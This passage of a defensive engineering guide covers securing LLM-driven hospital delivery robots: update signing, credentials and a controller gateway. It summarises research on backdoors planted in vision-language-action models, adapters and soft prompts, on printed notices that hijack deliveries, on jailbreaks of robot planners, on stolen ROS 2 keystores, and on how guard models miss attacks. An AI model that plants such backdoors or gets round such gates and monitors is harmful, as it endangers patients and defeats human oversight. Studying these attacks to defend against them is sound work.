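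Revocation takes effect only when the system that accepts the credential receives notice of it. If robots fetch the revocation list once an hour, a stolen certificate may work for up to an hour after it is revoked, and longer on a robot that is out of contact. Operator tokens have a similar weakness because some servers accept them until they expire, without checking whether the account is still active. If tokens last eight hours, a dismissed porter could request deliveries for the rest of the shift. Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay but make staff log in more often, so the task server should check the account each time it signs a grant.

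Maintenance logins need stricter limits than any other credentials except the authority and signing keys, because a technician with administrator rights may be able to read node keys, turn SROS2 off or replace the gateway. Moulard and colleagues advise against default or fixed passwords and suggest allowing access from only a few machines, or only from someone standing next to the robot. These limits protect only the robot's side of the system. Ubuntu's *The State of Robotics* (2022) reported five critical flaws in TUG robots, which hundreds of hospitals used, and the CISA advisory located the flaws in the robots' central server. The hospital's inventory should therefore include the logins for its own task server and the supplier's support staff.

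The hospital should rehearse revocation, for example by treating a randomly chosen robot as stolen and timing how long the others keep accepting its credentials. It can do this for every credential in the table except the update-signing key, which the supplier controls. If a thief copies that key, the robots will accept the thief's software as genuine, and the supplier can't use the same key to send a trustworthy correction. Before delivery, the supplier therefore has to give the robots a separate way to verify a replacement key.

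## The model and the update supply chain

An attacker doesn't need the supplier's update-signing key if they can tamper with a file before the supplier signs it. The delivery robot's updates contain files from many sources besides the supplier's own engineers.

### What an update can replace

An update may include *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, and *adapters*, small files of extra weights that adjust a large model to a particular job. It may also include prompts, skills, ROS packages, firmware (the software inside devices such as motors and scanners) and the gateway's rules. The hospital should ask the same questions about each part.

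| Part | Who builds it | Who should sign it | What to check at installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the vision model and VLA | An outside laboratory, then the supplier, who fine-tunes them | The supplier | The file is the one the supplier tested |
| Adapters | The supplier, a contractor or a stranger who publishes them | The supplier | The adapter matches the installed model |
| Prompts | The supplier and the hospital | Both | The text is the version that staff reviewed |
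| Skills | The supplier | The supplier | The gateway has a rule for every skill |
| ROS packages | The ROS project and many independent developers | The package's publisher, then the supplier | Every package is on the release list |
| Firmware | The makers of the devices | The maker and the supplier | The device verifies the signature itself |
| Gateway rules | The hospital's safety engineers | The hospital, with a key the supplier doesn't hold | No limit exceeds a fixed maximum |
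| Cloud planner model | The provider | Nobody whose signature the robot can check | Nothing, because the robot installs nothing |

A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved exactly this file, but not that they wrote or understood it. ROS packages, for example, come from many different owners, and many are obscure. Shen and colleagues examined 5,322 ROS-related repositories on GitHub and found 3,636 different owners. Only 76 of the repositories were marked as official, and more than 2,000 had fewer than five stars. Few outsiders are likely to have read an obscure package's code, though that doesn't mean the package is malicious.

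The gateway rules need their own signing key because they limit the damage the other parts can do. If one signature covered both the VLA and the speed limits, an attacker who got a malicious file into a release could remove the limits too.

### A planner that changes overnight

Robots commonly plan with a general-purpose model on a third party's server, according to *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025). The provider may replace the model without changing its name, perhaps to fix a fault or cut costs, and the hospital's earlier tests would then no longer apply. Samarakoon and colleagues found that some models followed hostile notes much more often than others, so an unannounced change could make the robot much easier to mislead without affecting its ordinary deliveries.

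If the provider offers fixed, dated versions, the hospital should use one, and the contract should require the provider to give notice before withdrawing it. The task server can also send the model 200 recorded requests each morning and compare its skill calls with approved ones. If a new model gets 2% of such requests wrong, the chance of seeing at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 18%. Some of the requests should contain hostile notices and false ward rules, because a new model may plan better and still be easier to mislead. If the results change without explanation, the hospital could stop sending medicines by robot until staff have repeated the full tests.

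### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, such as the tampered VLA's habit of taking the wrong rack when a yellow sticker is in view. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, define it by comparing a tampered model f with a clean model f₀:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) for ordinary inputs x,

f(x′) = y* for inputs x′ that contain the trigger.

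Here y* is the action the attacker has chosen. Because of the first condition, good performance on ordinary tasks can't rule out a backdoor. A robot could complete 1,000 deliveries successfully and still have a backdoor whose trigger appeared in none of them.

A backdoor's trigger can look ordinary. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses the states of everyday objects, such as an inverted cup or an open drawer. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a VLA backdoor that requires three conditions at once: a particular starting position of the robot, a two-part visual pattern and a phrase added to the instruction. The backdoor's training data also include examples that meet only one or two of these conditions, paired with the correct action, so that partial triggers have no effect. Testing every combination of 50 starting positions, 50 patterns and 50 phrases would take 125,000 trials, or about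 87 days at one trial a minute.

### Where an attacker can plant one

An attacker can offer a backdoored adapter for download. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, tested this on a ROS 2 system in which a language model turns a typed instruction into a structured command with a forward speed, a turning rate and a duration, and software then publishes the command on `/cmd_vel`. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 500 normal examples and 300 poisoned ones. Each poisoned example included an ordinary phrase for the robot as the trigger and gave a left turn as the answer, whatever the instruction.

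In a simulator and on a small robot car, the trigger led to a left turn against the user's instruction in 83% of trials on average. The models handled more than 93% of instructions without the trigger correctly. Xie and Wei-Kocsis don't give the number of trials in their main results, so it's unclear how precise these figures are. Their attacker controls only the fine-tuning, not what people later say to the robot. Because the trigger is such an ordinary phrase, an honest operator could set off the backdoor by accident.

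Xie and Wei-Kocsis also tried planting the backdoor one step earlier, in a plain-language instruction that the model wrote before the command. The trigger changed this instruction to a left turn, but the model's final command usually still followed the user's request. They conclude that a backdoor has to match the command format to affect the robot's movement. The delivery robot can't rely on this protection because its translation module converts the plan without using the nurse's original request, so a bad step in the plan would become a bad skill call.

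The backdoor in MuTRAP is in a *soft prompt*, a list of numbers that a robot's builders tune on examples and send with each request to steer the model towards the robot's job. Engineers can't review a soft prompt line by line as they would a written prompt, because it isn't readable text. The attacker must supply the tuning data or have access to the tuning itself, but needs no access to the robot or the provider's cloud model. To activate the backdoor, someone must later include a trigger word in a task. The hospital is exposed only if its provider accepts soft prompts.

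Al Nahian and colleagues tested two trigger words on each of seven language models, the newest from the generation of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. They counted an attack as successful if the plan contained every malicious step. They also ran one malicious plan on a real arm with a toy knife and a toy hand, which shows that a robot can execute such a plan but not how reliably.

Zhou and colleagues put the backdoor in a base VLA before anyone downloads it. Their attacker controls the whole model until its release, then has no access to the buyer's data or later training. Buyers usually fine-tune such a model for their own robot, which can overwrite a backdoor. *BadVLA* (2025) reported success rates above 95% for an earlier attack, but the rate was only 31.7% after Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the tampered model on clean data.

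The INFUSE attack first measures which parts of a model change during fine-tuning. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that produces the robot's movements. INFUSE plants the backdoor only in the stable parts, using an object such as a blue mug as the trigger. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, compared with 42.2% when the researchers spread the backdoor across the whole model.

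| Attack | What counts as success | Success rate | Ordinary tasks: tampered model | Ordinary tasks: clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter (Xie and Wei-Kocsis) | The robot turns left against the instruction | 83% | Over 93% | Nearly 100% |
| Soft prompt (Al Nahian and colleagues) | The plan contains every malicious step | 97.3–100% | 99.4–100% | Not reported on this measure |
| Base VLA: OpenVLA, simulated (Zhou and colleagues) | The robot fails its task | 95.3% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
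| Base VLA: π0.5, simulated | The robot fails its task | 85.9% | 90.7% | 96.8% |
| Base VLA: SpatialVLA, simulated | The robot fails its task | 91.7% | 40.8% | 42.7% |
| Base VLA: OpenVLA on a real arm | The robot fails its task | 79.8% | 28.3% | 29.3% |

The INFUSE rates measure lost performance and don't show that the robot made a movement the attacker chose. The formula is

attack success rate = (1 − tampered with trigger / clean with trigger) × (tampered without trigger / clean without trigger),

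with a maximum of 100%. In one test on the real arm, the task was to knock over an object. The tampered model succeeded in 8% of attempts with the mug in view and 44% without it, while the clean model succeeded in 45% and 46%. The attack success rate is therefore (1 − 8/45) × 44/46, or 78.6%. On the delivery robot, this would mean that `pick_up` fails whenever a blue mug is on the trolley. Such failures would delay blood samples, but they are less dangerous than an arm that reliably takes the wrong patient's rack.

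### Looking for a backdoor

Ordinary performance can still give a clue if the hospital has a clean model to compare against. The adapter's drop from nearly 100% to a little over 93% would mean up to 70 extra errors in 1,000 deliveries, which staff would notice. The soft prompt's worst figure, 99.4%, would mean only about six errors in total, which staff might well overlook.

Averages can also hide changes in individual tasks. With one of MuTRAP's models, the average success rate on six simulated household tasks rose from 68.8% to 70.7% after the attack, but the rate for working at a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5% and the rate for watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. Al Nahian and colleagues take the similar averages as evidence of stealth. Two clean models from separate training runs might differ as much, so these changes don't prove tampering, but they would give an engineer reason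 to investigate.

Trying random words may be an easy way to test for a backdoor. When Al Nahian and colleagues planted ten triggers with an older method, other words set off the malicious behaviour up to 71.6% of the time. Their own method reduced this to 2.5%. Even then, if each word has an independent 2.5% chance, 100 random words would expose the backdoor with a probability of 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. The chance may be lower with fewer triggers, and the test won't find a trigger that is an object rather than a word.

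Reading the training data is the best check when the attacker has supplied it. In the experiment by Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 37.5% of the examples were poisoned, so a reviewer who read 20 at random would almost certainly see one that pairs the instruction "forward" with a left turn. In MuTRAP, the share was about 10%, so the reviewer would need to read 50 for a 99.5% chance of seeing a poisoned example. Reading the data doesn't help if the attacker controls the tuning, because they can hand over clean data and train on something else. The hospital also can't read the data behind a base model that someone else has trained.

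INFUSE also remained effective against three technical defences. Heavily compressing the camera images left its success rate at 87.5%, adding visual noise left it at 91.5%, and resetting a fifth of the model's modules reduced it only to 90.4%.

Checking the output worked better for Xie and Wei-Kocsis. They gave a second language model the user's instruction and the proposed command, and blocked the command if the two didn't match. The attack success rate fell to about 20%, but each command took 8 to 9 seconds instead of less than one. That is too slow for steering but would be acceptable once per delivery, before the robot sets off. The checking model should come from a different source than the planner, or both might contain the same backdoor.

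### Keys stolen while engineers create them

A compromised ROS package can also steal the keys that protect the robot. Sakib, Romano Martinez and colleagues showed this in *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (2025), using a QCar2, a small self-driving research vehicle. The package altered the ROS 2 tools that engineers use to set up security. When an engineer created a keystore, the altered tools sent the new credentials to the attacker. Because the credentials were real, the attacker could pass authentication, join the robot's graph and publish false commands or sensor data. This was a proof of concept on one vehicle and doesn't show that criminals have used the method.

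The theft happens on the engineer's computer, possibly months before the robot reaches the hospital. If the thief copies the whole keystore, including the certificate authority's private key, the supplier has to replace the authority as well as revoke the stolen node certificates.

The supplier should therefore check the signatures of the packages it uses to create keys, and create the keys on an offline computer used for nothing else. Malicious tools could still copy the keys, but would need another way to get them off the computer, such as a memory stick. The robot's own keys can go in a hardware security module, a device that uses a key without revealing it. *Announcing REP-2015* describes ROS 2 support for keeping private keys in such modules instead of in plain files. An attacker who controls the robot's computer could still use the module to sign messages, but couldn't copy the key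 to another computer.

### Firmware that anyone can write

Unitree's robots don't check who made a firmware update. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that someone can alter an update and the robots will trust the result, and that the flaw appeared to affect all of the company's current products as of 26 February 2026.

Unitree encrypted the updates with a key that anyone could work out from the software on the robots. The same key encrypts and decrypts a file, so anyone who can read an update can also write one. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), by AHA!, the group that published the flaw, notes that the robot can't distinguish the manufacturer's firmware from an attacker's or a hobbyist's, and suggests using signatures. The robot would then hold only a public key, as with mission grants.

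MITRE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) rates the flaw at 7.8 out of 10 and says an attack needs local access and some action by a user. All three sources note that nobody had publicly documented a way to insert altered firmware without the owner's knowledge. AHA! supplied the description for the other two, so the sources don't independently confirm one another. None of them shows a fix. MITRE's record lists versions up to 26 February 2026 as affected, but that is the date of the disclosure, and AHA! had not tried to notify Unitree.

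A hospital could easily miss this flaw. NVD lists only Go1 and Go2 models as affected, so a search for the G1 humanoid would find nothing, even though the description covers all current products. The G1 EDU also has the flaw that INCIBE listed in August, which gives someone on the local network full control. AHA! warns that altered firmware could contain a backdoor that survives later updates. An attacker might therefore get in through a network flaw and then install altered firmware to keep access, though none of these sources describes anyone doing so.

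### Dividing the signing keys

The Update Framework (TUF) is a general design for distributing software securely, and Uptane is a version of it for cars. Both divide the signing among several roles, so that one stolen key isn't enough to take over every device. *ASSURED* (2018) describes a targets role, which signs descriptions of the software that devices may trust, and a timestamp role, which regularly signs a statement of the latest version even when nothing has changed. Uptane adds a director, which manages which software each vehicle should install. The delivery robot could use the following arrangement, in which the thresholds and lifetimes are invented.

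| Role | What it signs | Who holds the keys | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys to trust for the other roles | Five people, of whom three must sign; offline | One year |
| Targets | The version and fingerprint of each file | Three supplier engineers, of whom two must sign; offline | Three months |
| Snapshot | Which versions belong together | The supplier's release server | One week |
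| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest | A separate supplier server | One day |
| Director | Which release each robot should install | The hospital | One day |

The fingerprint is a *hash*, a short value computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The snapshot prevents harmful combinations of genuine files. For example, version 15 of the skill list might include a new way to open the drawer that the gateway rules first restrict in version 12. A robot with the new skills and older rules could open the drawer without that restriction, even though both files are properly signed.

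Requiring two of three signatures on each update makes it harder for an attacker to sign one with stolen keys, without letting one lost key halt all updates. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of stealing each key, the chance of getting at least two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. This calculation does not hold if all three engineers keep their keys on the same server, because the thefts are then no longer independent.

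When an update is due, the robot reads the timestamp and checks its signature and expiry, then does the same for the snapshot and the targets list. It also checks that the hospital's director has assigned this release to this robot. After the download, it checks each file against its hash and installs the release on an unused part of its storage, leaving the working version untouched. It restarts in its charging bay, tests its brakes, sensors and gateway, and returns to the old version if anything fails.

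The hospital shouldn't update all 40 robots at once. A technician could test the update on one robot in a workshop, then on four robots on the wards for three days. If each of the four makes 25 deliveries a day, they would make 300 in total. If the update causes an error in one delivery in 200, the chance of at least one error during the ward trial is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. The next group might be 15 robots, followed by the remaining 20. An urgent security fix may justify a faster schedule, since robots keep the flaw until they're updated.

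After each stage, the hospital needs to know what software the robots are running. In Uptane, a vehicle sends a manifest containing a signed statement from each component about its software. The same kind of report from the delivery robots would show that three of them had missed an update. A compromised robot's report would be less reliable, because malicious software might sign a false statement.

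### Three attacks on the update

The damage from a stolen key depends on the key's role. According to *Baseline functionality for security and control of commodity IoT devices* (2018), TUF is designed to withstand the compromise of signing keys. On the delivery robot, a thief with the timestamp key could keep announcing the same snapshot as the latest, which would hide new updates until that snapshot expired a week later. To approve a malicious file, the thief would need two targets keys, and to get it installed, the snapshot, timestamp and director keys as well.

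In each case, three root holders sign a new list that omits the stolen key. The root role therefore gives the robots a separate way to verify a replacement key after a theft. Someone who stole three root keys could replace every other key, including the director's, and technicians would have to reinstall the software on all 40 robots by hand.

Suppose an attacker instead offers a robot running version 41 a properly signed copy of version 38, which has a known flaw. The robot should store the lowest version number it will accept where an update can't lower it, and reject anything below that number. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) cites two studies that found Uptane vulnerable to this attack because the car didn't verify the update properly at installation. Later versions of Uptane may have fixed this, but the component that installs the file still has to check the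 version itself, even if another computer has already done so. *ASSURED* adds that Uptane lets some small components check only the director's data, so a stolen director key would be more dangerous for a simple motor controller than for the robot's main computer.

This protection can prevent recovery from a faulty update. If version 42 is faulty, the robots must be able to return to 41, so the minimum version should stay at 41 until the hospital has completed its trial of 42 and accepted it. If the fault appears later, the supplier can release version 41's software again as version 43.

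An attacker can also keep robots on an old version by blocking their connection to the update server. The timestamp then expires after a day, and the robot should alert staff and refuse to install anything until it gets a new timestamp. It should keep making deliveries, because otherwise anyone who could block the server could shut down the whole fleet.

A malicious file passes all of these checks if it comes from its legitimate builder. The supplier might download a base VLA with a backdoor like INFUSE, fine-tune it in good faith and sign it, and the signatures, versions and hashes would all be correct. Feng and colleagues' recommendations for ordinary software include dependency scanning and reproducible builds. In a reproducible build, two parties compile the same source code separately and compare the results, which reveals anything that one build computer added. It doesn't reveal malicious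 source code, and it is of little use for a model, because repeating the training with the same poisoned data would reproduce the backdoor.

The hospital then depends on limits outside the file. The gateway rules have a different signer, so the tampered VLA can't raise its own speed limit or open the medicine drawer. A staged release helps only if the trigger happens to appear during the trial, while at most five robots have the file.

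Returning to the previous version may not remove the backdoor either, because the supplier could have built several releases on the same base model. The release list should record the base model, adapter and training data used for each version. If blue mugs turn out to cause failures, the supplier can use it to find every affected release. Until the supplier provides a replacement built on a different base model, the hospital can disable `pick_up` on all 40 robots and have nurses load the racks by hand.

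## The controller gateway

Every skill call passes through the controller gateway, so the hospital can disable `pick_up` on all 40 robots with one new rule. A false ward rule, a notice on a door, an order from a stolen phone and a tampered cloud model mislead the robot in different ways, but each normally has to produce a skill call before the robot moves. The gateway can reject that call without any information about how the robot was misled.

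Researchers have concentrated on this stage too. Liu and colleagues surveyed 61 defences, which focus mostly on checking actions and monitoring the robot as it runs. They found comparatively little work on memory, networks or trust between robots, where a false message may start.

Some attacks bypass the gateway. A program with permission to publish on `/cmd_vel` can drive the wheels directly, and so can someone who alters the motor controller's firmware or connects a device to its cable. A VLA inside the `pick_up` skill may send movement commands straight to the arm after the gateway has approved only the call to that skill. Other attacks give the gateway false sensor readings, so its checks rely on wrong information.

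### Eight checks in order

Suppose the task server signs the grant for the blood samples at 14:05. At 14:10, robot 17 is carrying the rack, and its translation module sends a `drive_to` call for laboratory reception at 0.8 m/s, which passes every check.

| Check | What must be true | The valid command |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Command format | The call names a known skill and contains exactly the required fields | `drive_to`, one destination, one speed |
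| 2. Sender | The call comes from the robot's language software | It arrives on `/skill_request`, where SROS2 lets only that software publish |
| 3. Freshness | The call is less than a second old and its counter has increased | 0.1 s old; counter 12 follows 11 |
| 4. Mission grant | The signature is valid, the grant names this robot, and the mission is neither expired nor finished | Grant 80413, robot 17, valid until 14:35 |
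| 5. Permitted skill | The grant includes the skill | The grant includes driving |
| 6. Parameter limits | Destination, speed and objects are within the grant and the gateway's own settings | Reception is the approved destination; 0.8 m/s is the maximum |
| 7. Current state | The robot is ready for the action and in the right place | Rack on board, arm folded, drawers shut |
| 8. Physical limits | The robot can stop before the nearest obstacle | It needs 0.41 m and has 3 m |

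At 14:20, after the delivery, the language software sends the same command again because of a fault or an attack. The format and sender are correct, but the command is ten minutes old and fails the freshness check. An attacker who controls the language software could give the command a new time and counter, but it would then fail the grant check because the mission is finished.

On another trip, a notice misleads the planner model into calling `open_drawer` for the medicine drawer. The call is fresh and comes from the right software under an active grant, but it fails the fifth check because the grant doesn't include that skill.

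In the third invalid command, the planner calls `hand_over` while the robot is still 30 m from reception. The grant permits the skill and the call specifies the right place, but the call fails the check on the robot's current state.

The order of the checks mainly saves computing time, because the gateway doesn't need to calculate a stopping distance for an expired command. A command has to pass all eight checks, so a different order would give the same decision but might log a different reason for it. The gateway should also reject an unclear command instead of guessing. If the call names a rack that isn't on the robot's list, choosing the nearest rack could deliver the wrong patient's samples.

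After approving an action that lasts several minutes, the gateway has to keep checking it, because a visitor may step into the corridor or a nurse may cancel the delivery. While the robot drives, the gateway must repeat the check on physical limits for every velocity that the navigation node proposes, perhaps 20 times a second, and keep checking that the grant is still active.

### Stopping distance and false scans

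The eighth check uses the stopping distance

d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. At 1.2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.25 s and braking at 1.5 m/s², the distance is 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78 m. The earlier figure of 1.26 m assumed a slower reaction and gentler braking. Both depend on the robot's load and the floor, so the gateway should use the worst values that engineers have measured.

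If the laser scanner reports a trolley 1 m ahead, the robot can continue at 1.2 m/s for the moment. If the trolley is only 0.6 m ahead, the robot has to slow down. Solving the equation for speed gives the fastest it may go:

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad) = 1.02 m/s.

A clearance of 0.78 m assumes the obstacle stays still. The robot needs 0.25 + 1.2/1.5 = 1.05 s to stop from 1.2 m/s, and a person walking towards it at the same speed covers 1.26 m in that time. The gateway would then have to require 0.78 + 1.26 = 2.04 m of clear space.

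Now suppose a visitor is standing 0.6 m ahead, but an attacker's false scan puts the distance at 3.5 m. The gateway compares 0.78 m with 3.5 m and approves the speed. Half a second later, the robot hits the visitor at 1.2 m/s. The calculation in the log is correct, because the error was in the scan.

To catch this error, the robot needs a safety controller that measures distance with its own sensor, receives the reading over its own cable and can stop the motors without a ROS 2 message. If the controller reads the distance from `/scan`, it gets the same false number as the gateway. A second laser scanner may not be enough either, because one bright light could blind both. A contact bumper or an ultrasonic sensor would at least fail in different ways from a laser scanner.

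The safety controller must also react early enough for the robot to stop in time. If it first responds when the visitor is 0.6 m away, the robot travels 0.30 m before braking begins and hits the visitor at √(1.2² − 2 × 1.5 × 0.30) = 0.73 m/s, with about 38% of the energy of a full-speed impact. The trigger distance should be at least 0.78 m for a stationary person, and more if people may be walking towards the robot.

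In their case for robot safety, Tsai and colleagues assume that other components can't bypass the safety mechanism and that the robot still has enough information, time and control to act safely. They say an attack that compromises the mechanism itself needs a separate security analysis. For the delivery robot, that analysis should cover who can change the trigger distance. The safety controller should have no network connection, and changing its settings should require a technician to open the robot.

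### Safe missions that nobody authorised

The safety controller wouldn't stop the robot from taking the blood samples to the wrong room, because the drive itself is safe. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) call this kind of attack "safety-compliant mission hijacking" in *AuthGuard-R*. In their main example, also a hospital delivery, an operator authorises a robot to take medicine to Nurse Station 101, but a printed notice says that Station 101 is closed and directs deliveries to Station 103. The new route is free of collisions, and every movement is within the speed limit.

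AuthGuard-R places two gates between the planner and the motion controller. The authorisation gate compares each proposed action with a signed mission, which resembles the delivery robot's grant, and an independent safety gate checks the action's physical effects. The robot acts only if both accept:

execute = authorised(action, state, time) AND safe(action, state).

Software also labels each part of a proposed action with its source. A camera may report that a door is closed, but a destination read from text in a camera image can't replace the one in the signed mission. High-risk actions, such as entering a restricted area, can require approval from a second person.

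Chepuri and Srivastava first built 11 attacks that were physically safe but unauthorised. As they intended, the safety gate alone accepted all 11. With both gates, the system rejected every attack and accepted all seven legitimate actions. They then put hostile instructions into the observations of two language models to see how often the models proposed an unauthorised action.

| Planner | Prepared attacks | Attacks adapted to its replies |
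|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

The authorisation gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions. The planners differed widely, which is a good reason not to rely on a planner to limit its own authority. The 109 rejections are weaker evidence than 109 independent tests would be, because the gate applies fixed rules and the trials covered only six types of attack, so many of the rejections probably retested the same rule. Chepuri and Srivastava also used symbolic actions, without a simulator or a physical robot, and didn't measure the delay.

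One mission was supposed to let the robot return to its base only when the battery was low, but the signed policy didn't include that condition, so the gate accepted an unwanted return. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. On the hospital's delivery robot, a missing condition in a grant template could affect every delivery of that type, so engineers need to test the templates as carefully as the signature check.

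The gate also depends on a correct estimate of the robot's position. If the robot is outside Room 103 but its software places it outside Room 101, the gate may approve a handover in the wrong room. The signed grant can't correct that error, but a door plate or a barcode might reveal it.

### Checking plans for harm

An authorised mission can still be harmful, as with the nurse's order to leave sedatives in the playroom. Several research systems try to detect such harm before the robot moves. They trust different information, so they can stop different attacks.

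*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which gives a language model a few general safety rules and a map of the robot's surroundings. The model turns the rules into precise restrictions, such as "never enter region 4", in a formal language called temporal logic. Ordinary software then checks the robot's plan against these restrictions and replaces it if it breaks one. The model that writes the restrictions never receives the user's request, so a hostile request can't influence it directly.

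Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with ten versions of each of seven harmful requests in three simulated settings. Prompts from RoboPAIR made the unprotected GPT-4o planner produce unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could see the guard's internal state. It blocked none of the ten safe tasks. It also stopped all 35 harmful requests on a physical Jackal robot.

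The guarantee covers only the restrictions the model writes. In some of the failures, RoboGuard didn't identify a hammer as a possible weapon. When the researchers removed the model's step-by-step reasoning, the attack success rate in the office tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures.

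*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate. A language model reads the user's command and looks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the person receiving help. Software matches each hazard to a human-written template, and fixed rules then accept the command, reject it or ask for more information.

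An accepted command gets a *task safety contract*, which has three kinds of condition. An invariant must hold throughout the task, a guard must hold before a particular action, and an abort condition stops the robot. For the blood samples, an invariant might keep the speed below 0.8 m/s, a guard might require a staff member to be at reception before the handover, and an abort condition might be a missing rack. SafeGate checks the whole plan against the contract before the robot starts, then checks the conditions again before and after each action.

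Obi and colleagues report that, on their own benchmark, SafeGate accepted none of 100 unsafe commands and blocked 6 of 83 safe ones. RoboGuard accepted 39 of the unsafe commands and blocked 21 of the safe ones, a far worse result than in its developers' tests. The benchmark included dangers that no general rule mentioned, such as delivering a bottle with unknown contents. Each team chose its own tasks, so neither set of results predicts how often the systems would fail in a hospital. Obi and colleagues also used a fixed set of commands and didn't search for wording that would mislead SafeGate's model.

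*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) looks for harm that emerges over several steps. For example, a robot might put medicine in a box, complete other tasks and then throw the box away, though no single action looks dangerous. PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the scene, and a language model judges each action in turn. After each safe action, another model call updates the description.

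The step-by-step method found more malicious plans with some weaker models, but raised more false alarms with three others. When Grok-3-mini judged whole plans, 7.1% of its alarms were false. When it judged them step by step with PROTEA, 31.1% were false, and it found slightly fewer of the malicious plans (94.6% instead of 95.5%). The model treated actions such as approaching a bin as evidence of harm. Altaweel and colleagues assume that both the judging model and the description of the world are trustworthy.

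*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a check on the robot's motion rather than on the meaning of its plan. Software uses recordings of the robot's past movements to calculate every position it could reach if it followed the plan, allowing for noise. If this *reachable set* touches an obstacle, the software adjusts the plan. If it can't find a safe adjustment within one time step, the robot returns to an earlier safe plan.

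The guarantee assumes that the robot detects every obstacle instantly, that obstacles stay still and that the robot can brake within a known number of steps. A false scan breaks the first assumption, and a visitor walking down the corridor breaks the second. The calculation is designed to overestimate the area the robot might reach, so it may reject some safe movements in a narrow corridor.

| System | What it trusts | Harmful or unauthorised cases missed | False stops | Delay |
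|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthGuard-R (Chepuri and Srivastava) | Signed mission, clock and robot's position | 0 of 109 | 0 of 7 | Not measured |
| RoboGuard (Ravichandran and colleagues) | Shielded language model and map | 2.3–5.2% of attacks | 0 of 10 | One model query of about 4,330 tokens |
| SafeGate (Obi and colleagues) | Language model that reads the command; hazard templates | 0 of 100 | 6 of 83 | Not measured |
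| PROTEA with Grok-3-mini (Altaweel and colleagues) | Judging model and description of the world | 5.4% | 31.1% of alarms | Not measured; up to two model calls per action |
| Reachability (Hafez and colleagues) | Obstacle sensing and recorded movements | No collisions if the assumptions hold | More likely in tight spaces | Adjustment limited to one time step |

The false-stop column matters to a hospital because nearly all its deliveries are legitimate. At its rate of 6 in 83, SafeGate would wrongly stop about 72 of 1,000 deliveries a day. PROTEA's figure is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of safe plans stopped, so it would be much higher where attacks are rare. If a judge wrongly flagged only 1% of deliveries and one in 10,000 was malicious, staff would see about 100 false alarms for each real attack.

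The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) places semantic checks like RoboGuard's in a slow loop that runs about once a second. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s travels about 1.2 m between checks, which is more than its stopping distance. The hospital could use a language model to review the plan before the robot departs or after its destination changes, and leave the repeated distance checks to faster software.

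### When the second model makes the same mistake

Having a second language model approve the plan protects the gateway less if the same notices tend to mislead both models. Suppose the planner follows hostile notices 10% of the time and the second model approves 10% of bad plans. If their failures are independent, a bad plan gets through in 1% of cases. If a notice that misleads the planner also misleads the second model 60% of the time, the figure rises to 6%.

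The failures may well be related, because the models may come from the same developer or have been trained on similar data. They may also read the same notice or receive the same false report that a corridor is empty. In the experiment by Samarakoon and colleagues, a second call to GPT-4o missed roughly 15% of the bad plans it was supposed to catch.

Using a second model from another developer may help, but controlling what that model reads is more important. The hospital could give it the fields of the mission grant and the proposed skill calls, but not the camera image or the text of the notice. The model could then detect that the plan goes to the store room while the grant names reception, although ordinary software can make that comparison more reliably. The second model is more useful for questions that no written rule covers, such as whether a playroom is a sensible place for sedatives.

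A model that receives only the grant may reject a sensible detour around a real spill, because it has no information that the spill is blocking the approved route. RoboGuard's model does receive the map, but an attacker could try to influence the model through it, for example if the robot's software used writing on an object as the object's name. Ravichandran and colleagues tested attacks through the user's request, so their results don't show how RoboGuard would handle a hostile label in the map.

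### Attacks on the gateway itself

An attacker who can't get a command past the gateway may try to bypass it, weaken it or make it fail. The permission table for ROS 2 should already make the gateway the only publisher on `/cmd_vel`. Engineers also need to look for other connections to the motor controller, such as a USB port or the manufacturer's remote-control radio, and test whether each can move the wheels while the gateway is off.

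Developers often need a debug mode that records violations without blocking them. If a robot leaves the workshop in this mode, it will log prohibited commands but still carry them out. The hospital should use a version of the gateway without this option. If technicians need debug mode for repairs, a physical key could enable it while the safety controller limits the robot to 0.3 m/s.

Rules that software can change while the robot is running are another weakness, because an attacker could raise the speed limit from 1.2 to 12 m/s instead of defeating the parameter check. The gateway should load signed, read-only rules when it starts, and the safety controller should enforce a fixed maximum that those rules can't raise. SafeGate creates a subtler problem because it prompts the user to write a new template when it finds a hazard that isn't in its library. On a busy ward, a nurse might write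 one that allows the action. New templates should go to the hospital's safety engineers instead.

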